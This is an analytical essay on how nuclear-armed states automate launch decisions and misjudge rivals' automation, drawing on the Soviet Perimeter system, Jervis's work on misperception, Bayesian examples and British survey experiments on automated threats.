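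Britain relies on sealed letters, rather than an automated system, in case an attack destroys its government. Each prime minister writes the letters, which contain instructions for the commanders of the missile submarines. The commanders have to judge from what they can learn at sea whether the government has been destroyed. The arrangement works because at least one submarine is always on patrol and hard to find, so its crew need not hurry. French missile submarines also patrol continuously, so France can likewise wait before it retaliates.

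### North Korea

North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state known to have put the word "automatically" into a published law on nuclear use. The law, passed in September 2022, gives the leader sole command of the nuclear forces. If an enemy attack endangers their command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. The quoted wording is from the state news agency's English version.

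The text does not mention sensors, computers or AI, so "automatically" could describe either a dead hand system or a standing order for missile officers to fire if they lose contact with the leadership. The standing order would be a form of pre-delegation, and the risk would be that officers mistake a communications failure for an attack. A communications failure could also set off a dead hand system, with nobody there who might hesitate.

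The clause is obviously meant as a threat. South Korea has said it would strike the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack, and North Korea uses the law to warn South Korea and the United States that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation. To deter them, it needs them to believe this, whatever equipment it has. The law is therefore weak evidence of how far North Korea has automated its command and control, though it is good evidence that the regime fears a strike on its leadership. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, an opinion article by Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), describes the country's decision-making as almost entirely unknown to outside analysts.

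### India and Pakistan

India set out its basic nuclear command arrangements in 2003. A Political Council under the prime minister is the only body that can authorise nuclear use, and an Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its orders. India also pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but kept the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack. The government said it had reviewed alternative chains of command for retaliation in case the first failed.

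India's government has disclosed almost nothing about AI in its nuclear command and control. Saalman notes that a 2022 report by India's defence production department covers many military uses of AI without using the word "nuclear". In interviews in 2018, Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Retired officers have been more forthcoming and have called for human oversight and transparency. In a 2023 newspaper article, for instance, P. Menon urged India to declare that it would not let AI launch nuclear weapons.

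Saalman finds AI in the production of missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and in software that helps run new warships, including nuclear vessels. The use of AI in factories is weak evidence of who or what would order a launch. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, an Indian officer acknowledged that India had used an AI targeting system, with a claimed accuracy of 94 per cent, in the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. This is also weak evidence about nuclear launch decisions, because a government that tolerates an error in about one target in seventeen in a conventional campaign may still refuse to use similar software with its nuclear weapons.

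Pakistan has warned at the United Nations that using AI in nuclear weapon systems could lead to miscalculation and accidents. Horowitz suggests that Pakistan may be among the states more tempted to automate, because it might doubt its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Both could be right, since Pakistan could be sincere about the danger and still feel pressure to accept it. There is very little public evidence of what Pakistan has built.

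### Do these amount to national views?

People within each country disagree about automation, so phrases such as "the American view" can be misleading. In the United States, Lowther and McGiffin supported a form of automation that Depp and Scharre want the government to rule out. Some Chinese scholars expect AI to steady a crisis, while others expect it to make one worse. Russians disagree about which parts of the command system machines should run. The comparison between countries is also arguably uneven, because it sets the official policy of an open country against scattered quotations from closed ones.

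Disagreement among a country's experts has limited bearing on the 2019 claim. The claim concerns the risks a state accepts, and each government ultimately adopts one set of launch procedures. But a minority opinion can become policy under a new leader or mislead a rival. A Chinese analyst who wanted to show that Washington planned a dead hand could quote Lowther and McGiffin's article, which is on a website of the US Air Force's university.

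A more serious problem is that the public record is thin. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds "limited clarity on national positions". *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), written for the US State Department, could call it only "likely" that the United States, Russia and China would explore nuclear uses of AI. With so few sources, errors also spread easily. Nazir and Imtiaz cite Saalman's survey for the claim that China has applied AI to managing warships and evaluating threat patterns, but her summary lists both uses under India.

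The record may also be biased, because much of what governments publish about AI and nuclear weapons is reassurance. A state that publishes more will therefore tend to look more careful. Analysts have to judge secretive states by their most alarming weapons and laws, because little else is visible. The United States could be less cautious, and Russia less reckless, than they appear.

These weaknesses rule out any confident ranking of the nine states by how much risk they accept, but the states still differ. American officers resisted nuclear-armed drones while Russia developed one, and North Korea published a law that contradicts the spirit of what the United States, Britain and France promised that same year.

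Nuclear-armed states agree most on keeping the launch decision under human control. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses the statement by Biden and Xi as "low-hanging fruit", since hardly any leader would want to give up that power. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, considers the use of AI across the rest of the command system a harder problem. Alice Saltini's 2023 study, as Zatsepina summarises it, supports his concern. It found that the five recognised nuclear powers all insisted on human control but differed considerably on what AI should be allowed to do in early warning, reconnaissance and decision support.

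## The Soviet Perimeter system and what outsiders could know of it

Perimeter, the only case behind the 2019 claim, was a Soviet dead hand system of the 1980s. It is also called Dead Hand, although some Soviet officials used that name only for its automatic trigger. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from retired officers and engineers who spoke to Americans after the Cold War, and they disagree about whether anyone had to approve a launch.

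### The reported sequence

Horowitz and colleagues describe roughly the following sequence, based on interviews and press accounts:

1. The leadership activates the system in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff, the top military headquarters.
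4. It waits for a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, in case an order to halt arrives.
5. If no order arrives, it transfers launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
6. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

The rest of the time the system lies "semi-dormant", according to a magazine article by Nicholas Thompson quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). It was only one of several backups. A Russian news agency report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* describes flying command posts that could trail an eight-kilometre antenna and order launches from the air.

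This design makes some accidents unlikely. A satellite fault like the one in 1983 could not set the system off, because the sensors react to explosions on Soviet soil, not to reports of distant launches. But the safeguards could fail together. If a Soviet warhead exploded by accident near Moscow during a crisis, the explosion could trip the sensors and also cut the lines to the General Staff, leaving the officers in the bunker as the last check.

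### Was there a person at the end?

The fullest testimony comes from Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with Cold War planners. Four of the Soviet witnesses talked about Dead Hand:

| Witness | Position | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | General responsible for the missile forces' control systems | In place; once activated, sensors would launch the command rockets and nobody would need to push a button |
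| Vitalii Kataev | Adviser on strategic arms to the Communist Party's Central Committee | Working by the early 1980s; the leadership could fire the rockets itself or release them to automatic triggers |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff strategist | Command rockets existed, but the General Staff rejected an automatic system as too dangerous |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said his team designed the trigger | Never put into practice |

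Surikov said that two of his superiors had approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Yet Korobushin had told the same interviewer, John Hines, nine months earlier that the system was in place. Korobushin may have opposed Surikov's version and supported another, or one of the two men may have misremembered or misled Hines.

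Danilevich was inconsistent within a single interview. He first described the system as already built, with rockets that would launch after ground shocks indicated a massive strike. Later he said the idea had gone no further because such automation could start a nuclear war by accident.

These accounts are easiest to reconcile if the Soviet Union deployed the command rockets but left the decision to fire them with a human crew. Horowitz and colleagues note that the denials may refer only to a fully automatic version. David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* likewise says that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but built one with a crew in a bunker. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the missile forces and Thompson's main source, also accepted that an officer would be in the bunker.

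The testimony of Korobushin and Kataev does not fit this explanation, because neither man mentioned a crew. Kataev said the basic expectation was that every decision maker would be dead by the time the rockets fired. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, with Kataev taking part. The written record also comes from notes, not a tape, and Korobushin may have wanted to impress an American visitor. But he had run the control systems himself and was better placed than Danilevich to know what equipment was in service. A system with a crew is more likely, but the testimony doesn't settle the matter.

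Later descriptions also vary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes one man with a launch button, while Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers in the bunker.

Even if there was a crew, it may have been a weak safeguard. Thompson (2009) imagines a soldier alone underground, with a checklist to follow and every sign that the enemy has destroyed his country. When he asked Yarynich whether he would launch in that situation, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Blair's view of missile crews would imply that such a crew was just part of the machine. Whether that is right depends largely on what the crew could find out independently. If everything the officers knew came from the sensors and the dead telephone lines, they would have had little basis for overruling the system.

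### Why Moscow kept it secret

A dead hand system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 satire *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and fails to announce it in time. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), gives three reasons why the Soviets kept their real system secret. Officials were secretive by habit, they feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly to deter themselves.

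Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, explained this last reason. The system was meant to stop an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying the point was to "cool down all these hotheads". Leaders who received an ambiguous warning could activate Perimeter and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, and if it was true, the Soviet Union would still retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

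By Korobushin's figures, the leaders would otherwise have had less than 13 minutes to decide whether to launch. Soviet radars would have confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. The launch order took 13 seconds to reach the missiles, which needed about a minute to get ready.

In the earlier launch example, F = 30,000 and M = 300. If Perimeter would preserve most of the retaliation even without a launch on warning, M might fall to 30, and the threshold for launching on a warning would rise from 0.99 to 0.999. This calculation leaves out the risk that Perimeter itself would misfire.

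The claim that restraint was the main purpose is open to doubt because it came out years later and flatters the people who worked on the system. Korobushin gave a different explanation when Hines asked him about Presidential Directive 59, an American strategy document that, according to press reports, suggested attacking Soviet leaders and command posts early in a war. He replied that Dead Hand would have made such attacks futile. The purpose he described was surviving decapitation rather than calming leaders, although the same equipment could do both.

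The Soviet Union also kept the ability to launch on warning. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could fire as soon as sensors detected an attack, and he was proud of having achieved it. Perimeter therefore gave leaders an alternative to a hasty launch, but they could still choose to launch on warning.

The pressure the alternative relieved would depend on whether leaders trusted it. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet officials did not believe their missiles and communications could withstand an attack and respond effectively. Perimeter addressed the communications but could not protect the missiles. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that by the time the system operated, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike.

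For Perimeter to calm Soviet leaders, they also had to know about it and understand it. Danilevich complained that the political leadership paid almost no attention to nuclear strategy after a 1972 exercise. If he was right, some of them may have given Perimeter little thought.

### A safety measure or a reckless machine

American descriptions of Perimeter, or Dead Hand, tend to emphasise the accidents it could cause. A report by RAND, an American research institute, analyses three ways the United States and Russia could stumble into nuclear war, including a false indication of attack from Perimeter. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* reports that when Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

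The two views are compatible, because Perimeter could make leaders less likely to launch on a false warning and still create a new way for a war to begin by mistake. It would make accidental war less likely overall only if the first effect was larger than the second. Depp and Scharre acknowledge both effects in War on the Rocks, saying that leaders could in theory deliberate longer, but that there would be an easier path to "nuclear annihilation in the event of an accident".

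Outsiders could not compare the effects because they did not know how often Soviet leaders might otherwise have launched by mistake, how reliable the sensors were, or what the bunker crew could do. An American who knew only about the sensors and rockets could reasonably conclude that Moscow accepted a frightening risk of accident, while a Soviet officer who worried mainly about a panicked decision in the Kremlin could just as reasonably think that Moscow had reduced the risk.

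### What the West saw and when

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union tested Perimeter by launching a missile from Kapustin Yar, near the Volga. About forty minutes later, an intercontinental missile took off from a silo in Kazakhstan. According to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), Western spy satellites monitored the launch, but it seemed unexceptional and people soon forgot it. Satellites could record both launches, but they could not show that a signal from the first rocket caused the second to fire, much less what would trigger the first launch in a war.

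Accounts of when the system entered service range from Kataev's "early 1980s" to 1985, the date in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Blair described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993, under the headline "Russia's Doomsday Machine", so Perimeter had probably been in service for at least eight years before the Western public could read about it. Yarynich also wrote about it for the newspaper, in an article whose title referred to the machine's "safety catch".

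Korobushin told Hines, who was working for the Pentagon, about Perimeter in December 1992. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel, gave a later date, writing that the United States learned of the system from one of its developers in 1993. It is unclear whether American intelligence knew before December 1992.

Many people still had not heard of Perimeter in September 2009, when Thompson's article and two books came out and Raz (2009) told American radio listeners that few had known of the system until recently. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, first published the Hines interviews that month, as History News Network's *1995 Contractor Study Finds that U.S. Analysts Exaggerated Soviet Aggressiveness* reported. Woolsey's surprise is odd, because he was running the CIA when Blair's article appeared. He may have missed the article, disbelieved it, or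 preferred not to say what he knew. According to Thompson, senior American and Russian officials were still reluctant to discuss Perimeter in 2009.

### Its status since the Cold War

Russian statements about whether Perimeter still works are brief and inconsistent. Timoshenko claimed that Russia took it off duty in June 1995 under the START I arms control treaty, at American insistence. The translator at Russian Defense Policy put a question mark after this claim. Depp and Scharre cite senior Russian officials who called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been "improved".

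The 2018 statement appears to be from Yesin, who had been the missile forces' chief of staff from 1994 to 1996 but was no longer a serving official. In an interview with a Russian weekly that November, he said that Perimeter was "functioning, and it is even improved". He also argued that Russia should adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive nuclear strikes if the United States deployed new missiles in Europe, so his remark was part of a warning to Washington. He did not explain how the system was activated or whether it used sensors.

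In July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand, as Perimeter is known, in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's "highly provocative" statements. Medvedev's remark contained no information about the system. Trump was reacting to a threat, and he gave no sign that he had judged how automatic Perimeter was or what risks Russia had accepted in keeping it.

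These statements show that Russians now mention Perimeter to intimidate the United States, whereas the Soviet Union hid it. But outsiders still do not know how much of the system runs without people, which is what they most need to know.

### How far the case supports the 2019 claim

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. After three decades of disclosures, specialists still cannot say with confidence whether its automatic trigger ever entered service, and American officials in the 1980s had much less information.

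The evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted different risks is weaker than the phrase "doomsday machine" suggests. If Danilevich and Surikov were right, the Soviet General Staff considered an automatic trigger and rejected it, and many American officers would have shared Danilevich's reason. Both countries had rockets for broadcasting launch codes, and in the American system someone had to press a button to launch the rocket. A Soviet system with sensors and a bunker crew would have gone further, because it could pass launch authority to junior officers after the leadership was dead. This is a difference of degree, but the gap is much larger if Korobushin and Kataev were right.

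Danilevich's testimony, although only one man's account, also fits the second-strike hypothesis, which predicts that automatic systems will matter less to a state that has become more confident of its ability to retaliate. He told Hines that Russia now relied on mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy, and that automatic systems no longer made much difference.

It is harder to show that the United States misjudged the Soviet Union, because not knowing about Perimeter is different from holding a false belief about the risks the Soviets accepted. American war plans and intelligence estimates from the 1980s could show whether officials thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. If they thought so while Perimeter was working, they were probably wrong.

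No such mistake is known to have caused escalation. The Soviet war scare of 1983, which involved the computer program VRYAN, arose from Soviet fears of an American attack, not from an American misreading of Perimeter. Horowitz and colleagues only infer the danger from the difference in views. To confirm the inference, historians would have to find a decision that a government made because it was wrong about its rival's automation, and trace an escalation to that decision.

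## How a state misreads a rival's automation

To judge what risks a rival has accepted, a government has to know whether the rival has an automated system, what would set it off, whether a person could stop it, and whether it is running. It also has to know how dangerous the rival's own leaders think the system is. A mistake about any of these can lead the government to misjudge the risks its rival has accepted. For instance, an American who had learned in 1985 that the Soviet Perimeter system existed could still have been wrong about the role of the crew in its bunker.

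### What outsiders can observe

Because automation "resides in software", as Horowitz and colleagues put it, its effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis. The same bunker, cables and computers could serve very different arrangements. For example, a program might compose a launch order and then wait for an officer to confirm it. A programmer could remove the wait by changing a few lines of code, yet the site would look the same in satellite images and the officer might still be at the desk.

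The owner could restore the wait just as easily. An accurate report about software may therefore be out of date within the hour, whereas a count of silos stays roughly correct for a while because silos take a long time to build. Peacetime observation is especially unreliable if the rival turns the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union reportedly planned to do with Perimeter.

Outsiders can sometimes see the hardware that automated systems need, such as sensors, antennas and command rockets. This hardware shows that a state could automate a launch, but seldom how far it has done so. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz name human sources and electronic intercepts as ways to check a government's claims about automation. They think states are very unlikely to share source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even the code would not show how the crew has trained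 or whether they would ever overrule the machine.

Official statements are easier to obtain, but the people who make them may not know the facts. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) suggested that governments learn about each other mostly through foreign ministries and tend to mistake the ministry's position for the whole government's. Foreigners who asked German diplomats about Nazi policy often misunderstood it because many of the diplomats did not know Hitler's plans or disliked them. Germany and Japan sometimes deliberately misinformed their own ambassadors. A diplomat who promises human control of nuclear weapons today could be sincere but not know what the missile forces' engineers have installed.

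### How existing beliefs fill the gaps

Jervis proposed that decision-makers fit new information into their existing theories, especially when the information is ambiguous or they are confident in the theory. He cites an experiment in which some playing cards had the wrong colour for their suit. People took longer to recognise these cards, and some at first mistook them for normal ones. An analyst who is sure that no sane government would automate a launch could similarly mistake a test of an automatic trigger for a routine communications exercise.

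Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. To someone looking with one eye, a nearby golf ball can make the same image on the retina as a distant basketball, and without other clues the viewer cannot tell them apart. He thought evidence about other states was often just as ambiguous, and that people who turned out to be wrong sometimes had as much evidence for their view as people who turned out to be right. But he thought decision-makers cling to an established view too long more often than they give it up too soon. An honest and competent intelligence service could therefore misread a rival's automation for years.

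Governments base some of these beliefs on what they know about themselves. Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that statesmen too often assume their counterparts see the world as they do, make little effort to check, and are surer of this than the evidence warrants. This mistake, called mirror imaging, can mislead a government even when it knows exactly what equipment its rival has. In the earlier worked example, the secure state acted on a doubtful warning only if it thought an attack at least 91 per cent likely, while the insecure state acted at 25 per cent. If the secure state assumed that its rival shared its threshold, it would expect the rival to do nothing about a warning that was 50 per cent likely to be real, but the rival would raise its alert level or delegate launch authority.

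Mirror imaging can also make a rival look more reckless than it is. A government that has automated part of its own launch process may find it hard to believe that a richer country with better computers has chosen not to. It might then dismiss that country's promises to keep humans in control as propaganda.

Governments also tend to think their own intentions are obvious. In 1907 and 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt played up American tension with Japan, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. British officials thought Roosevelt needed restraining instead and became less willing to cooperate with him. Jervis uses the case to show how a policy can backfire when its makers misjudge how others see them. American officials who know how carefully their country guards the launch decision could similarly fail to see how Lowther and McGiffin's article looks to officials in Beijing.

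Two governments can use the same words and mean different things. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned the American general there to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but the general was worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that. Jervis uses this example to show how a message can be misunderstood when sender and receiver have different concerns and information. A rival could misunderstand the phrase "human in the loop" in the same way unless the government using it specifies which step involves a human.

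Jervis also hypothesises that states see others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Outsiders see the finished policy and miss the bargaining, misunderstandings and disobedience behind it. When Germany and the United States quarrelled over Samoa in the late 1880s, their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy.

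This bias matters for nuclear automation because routine modernisation may introduce some of it without leaders noticing. If a contractor's new software skipped a manual check without any minister knowing, a rival that found out could conclude that the government had knowingly accepted the risk. The danger would be real, but the rival would have misjudged how much risk the government was willing to accept. The bias can also reassure people who should be worried, because an observer who imagines tight central control may assume that the rival has tested its system thoroughly and knows its faults.

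Jervis thought that states generally tend to see one another as more hostile than they are. Some officials regard suspicion as part of their job, and assuming the worst can feel like the safe choice. Training may add to this tendency. In one experiment he cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. An officer who has spent a career studying surprise attacks might likewise see a dead hand in what a radio engineer would take for a backup link. But Jervis warned that leaders would not necessarily gain by correcting for this tendency, because wrongly trusting a hostile state could do more harm than wrongly suspecting a friendly one.

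It is uncertain how well these hypotheses apply to nuclear automation. Jervis wrote mainly about how states judge each other's intentions, and most of his cases come from diplomacy before 1945. He also criticised earlier writers for forgetting that states are not individuals, and warned against applying findings from psychology to organisations without great care. An intelligence agency, unlike a person in a playing-card experiment, can assign people to argue against the prevailing view. Most of the records that might show these biases affecting estimates of a rival's launch system are secret.

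### Two observers and one test

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows how much a first impression can matter. Suppose two observers want to know whether a rival has automated part of its launch process. The sceptic, perhaps an officer whose own service would never automate a launch, puts the initial probability at 0.10. The worrier, perhaps an officer who has read a great deal about Perimeter, puts it at 0.40.

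Both then watch the rival test a system, and both think such a test is twice as likely if the rival has automated as if it hasn't. The rule is easiest to apply with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true / probability of the evidence if false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 2 here. The sceptic's odds rise from 1/9 to 2/9, a probability of 2/11, or about 0.18. The worrier's odds rise from 2/3 to 4/3, a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57. The sceptic still thinks the rival has probably not automated, while the worrier now thinks it probably has.

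Neither of them has reasoned badly. They saw the same test and agreed on what it was worth, yet the gap between their estimates grew from 30 percentage points to 39. More evidence would eventually bring them together, though perhaps slowly. The sceptic would need four such tests to go above 0.5, and the tests would have to be independent, so watching the same exercise four springs in a row would not be enough.

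Much of the available evidence is weaker than this test:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic, from 0.10 | Worrier, from 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test twice as likely if the rival has automated | 2 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| A boast about automation | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Evidence equally likely either way | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| No sign of any system | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The ratio for the boast assumes that a state with an automated system would boast 60% of the time, and a state without one would boast 50% of the time. The ratio for seeing no sign assumes that a real system would stay hidden 90% of the time. If the rival is good at keeping secrets, finding nothing should reassure an observer only slightly.

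Evidence that is equally likely under two explanations should not make an observer more confident in either, but people often treat it as support for what they already think. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the course at first fitted both that plan and an invasion equally well. They took it as confirmation of what they expected, and the invasion surprised them. Jervis thought they should have been a bit less confident in their interpretation, though he did not call it foolish.

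A launch that tests an automatic trigger can look much like one that tests a backup radio. If the sceptic decides that the launch was only a radio test, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sceptic's estimate that the rival has an automated system stays at 0.10. If the worrier thinks the launch was four times as likely if the rival has such a system, the worrier's estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.73. Their estimates are then 63 percentage points apart, and both can claim to have followed the evidence.

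In the example, automation is a single yes-or-no question, but real automation comes in degrees. The observers would also have to estimate what would trigger the system, who could stop it and what its owner thought of the danger. Even if they agreed that a system exists, they could disagree about all of these.

### Underestimating and overestimating a rival

A state can underestimate or overestimate the risks its rival accepts in automating command and control. It underestimates them if, for example, it believes a general must approve every launch when the rival lets a machine launch weapons if contact with the general is lost. It overestimates them if it believes the rival has such a machine when the rival has only improved the telephone line to the general.

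A state is more likely to underestimate how much risk a rival accepts in automation if the rival hides its systems, or if the state is cautious and assumes its rival is too (mirror imaging). Threats and boasts can lead it to overestimate that risk, as can the habit of seeing enemies as more hostile than they are. A government may encourage both errors at once by promising human control at the United Nations while its politicians threaten enemies with automatic retaliation.

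Underestimating a rival's risk acceptance also creates different dangers from overestimating it. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, links misperceptions of capabilities and intentions to war through routes that include overconfidence, unsuccessful coercion, arms races and pre-emptive strikes. A state that underestimates its rival's risk acceptance seems more likely to become overconfident and to attempt coercion that fails, because it expects the rival to hold back. A state that overestimates it seems more likely to enter an arms race or strike pre-emptively, because it thinks a catastrophe may be coming anyway.

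A state can also correctly predict that a rival would respond but misjudge how far it would go. As Jervis recounts, Japanese leaders had no doubt in 1941 that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many expected a limited war, followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Similarly, a government planning to bomb a radar might correctly expect retaliation but assume that the rival's leaders would choose its scale after the attack, when the rival had already set it in software.

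How much a state automates is an imperfect guide to how much risk it accepts. Some of Perimeter's makers later described it as a safeguard against hasty decisions. A government with no automatic launch system might keep its missiles on such high alert that it runs a greater risk of accidental war than a government that has one.

### Threats that tie the maker's hands

A state that automates to make its threats more believable wants its rivals to know about the system. The reasoning behind such threats goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who in the 1960s described nuclear crises as a competition in taking risks. Schwartz and Horowitz recount his example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the threat is hard to believe, because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, he might slip, and the other may give in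 to avoid the accident.

The game of chicken illustrates a more drastic method. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling argued that losing control can be an advantage in bargaining, but this works only if the other driver sees the wheel being thrown out.

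The political scientist James Fearon wrote about how leaders tie their own hands by making it more damaging for themselves to back down later. A leader who makes a public threat and then fails to carry it out looks inconsistent and may suffer politically at home. Political scientists call this harm an audience cost. The threat also gives the rival some information, because a leader who did not mean it would be less willing to risk that harm.

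A leader who has made a public threat can still back down and accept the embarrassment, and an officer with delegated authority can still decide not to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated system could commit a leader more firmly, because a computer would not take the damage of a nuclear war into account unless someone had programmed it to. They acknowledge that people would still have to design the system and switch it on, and might be able to override it. A prudent leader would want a secret override, to keep both the benefit of the threat and a way out of it, but a rival who suspected this would find the threat less convincing.

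This problem is worse because it is difficult to show software to an enemy. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that automated its response but could not prove it to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. The driver can no longer steer, and the other driver has no new reason to swerve. They conclude that such a system would reduce flexibility and make a crisis less stable.

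To see how dangerous this is, suppose the rival has in fact built a machine that would launch in 90 out of 100 cases in which someone crossed a stated red line, while the rival's leader, left to decide, would launch in only 5. Suppose also that each of the two observers' governments will cross the line if it thinks the chance of nuclear use is below 25 per cent.

After the test, the sceptic puts the chance that crossing the line leads to nuclear use at 0.18 × 0.90 + 0.82 × 0.05, or about 0.20. The sceptic's government therefore crosses the line. The machine has failed to deter it and has raised the true chance of nuclear use from 0.05 to 0.90. The worrier puts the chance at about 0.53, so the worrier's government stays back.

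With these numbers, a government would stay back if it thought the machine was at least 24 per cent likely to exist. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise argue that a claim about nuclear automation can work even if the target is not certain it is true. This also rewards bluffing, because a state that only pretended to have the machine would stop the worrier's government just as well, without the risk of a misfire.

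If states make the same claims whether or not they have such machines, the claims are not useful evidence that the machines exist. Schwartz and Horowitz list some reasons why a rival might still believe a claim. The state might be losing a war and ready to gamble, or its ruler might be known to distrust the army. A leader who announces that the system is running also risks his reputation, and rivals may more readily believe a state that has told the truth before. The last two reasons depend on rivals detecting lies, which is difficult when the lies are about software.

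A state that has built an automated system may also overestimate how well others understand it. Jervis suggested that people who have spent a long time on a plan tend to think their message about it will be clear to others. A government that has worked on such a system for years might believe that a few hints have given rivals fair warning. If a rival then crossed the system's threshold, the government could mistake the rival's ignorance for deliberate defiance.

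### What the British experiments measured

In the survey experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz reported in 2025, all respondents read a scenario in which Russia, still under President Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. Britain would have strong reasons to help Estonia, because both countries are in NATO. In the scenario, Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, but does not mention nuclear weapons.

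Respondents then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crossed this line. In the human-controlled version, Putin had given the Russian military the order. In the automated version, Russia's AI would launch the weapon if its early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to use them by mistake if NATO didn't. They also asked whether respondents would support crossing it.

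The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the British public, and about half read each version. Those given the automated version read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers cut this sentence, and the matching one about Putin, for the second survey in February 2024, because a real system might well have an override. This made the two versions more alike and the test harder. In October 2024, they gave the revised versions to 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both in random order.

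The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one. "Not significant" means that the difference was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

| Effect of automation | First public sample (800) | Second public sample (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
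| Perceived chance of use by mistake | Up over 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, not significant | Down about 9 points |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line after the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent after the human-controlled one. The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because on average they thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions, at just under 40 per cent, yet were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated.

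Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new kind of machine that nobody could bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to the public if they could point to an unprecedented machine. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test either explanation.

The sample of 117 MPs was small, but an effect of automation as large as the one among the public would probably have been detectable. Even a 3.6-point difference in perceived nuclear use between the human-controlled threat and the vague warning was statistically significant among the MPs. Automation may still have had an effect too small to detect in this sample.

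These experiments do not test whether people misread a rival's automation under uncertainty. In the automated version, participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed both the order and that the system was on. A real government would seldom have such confirmation. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken an automated threat, and they leave its exact role to later research.

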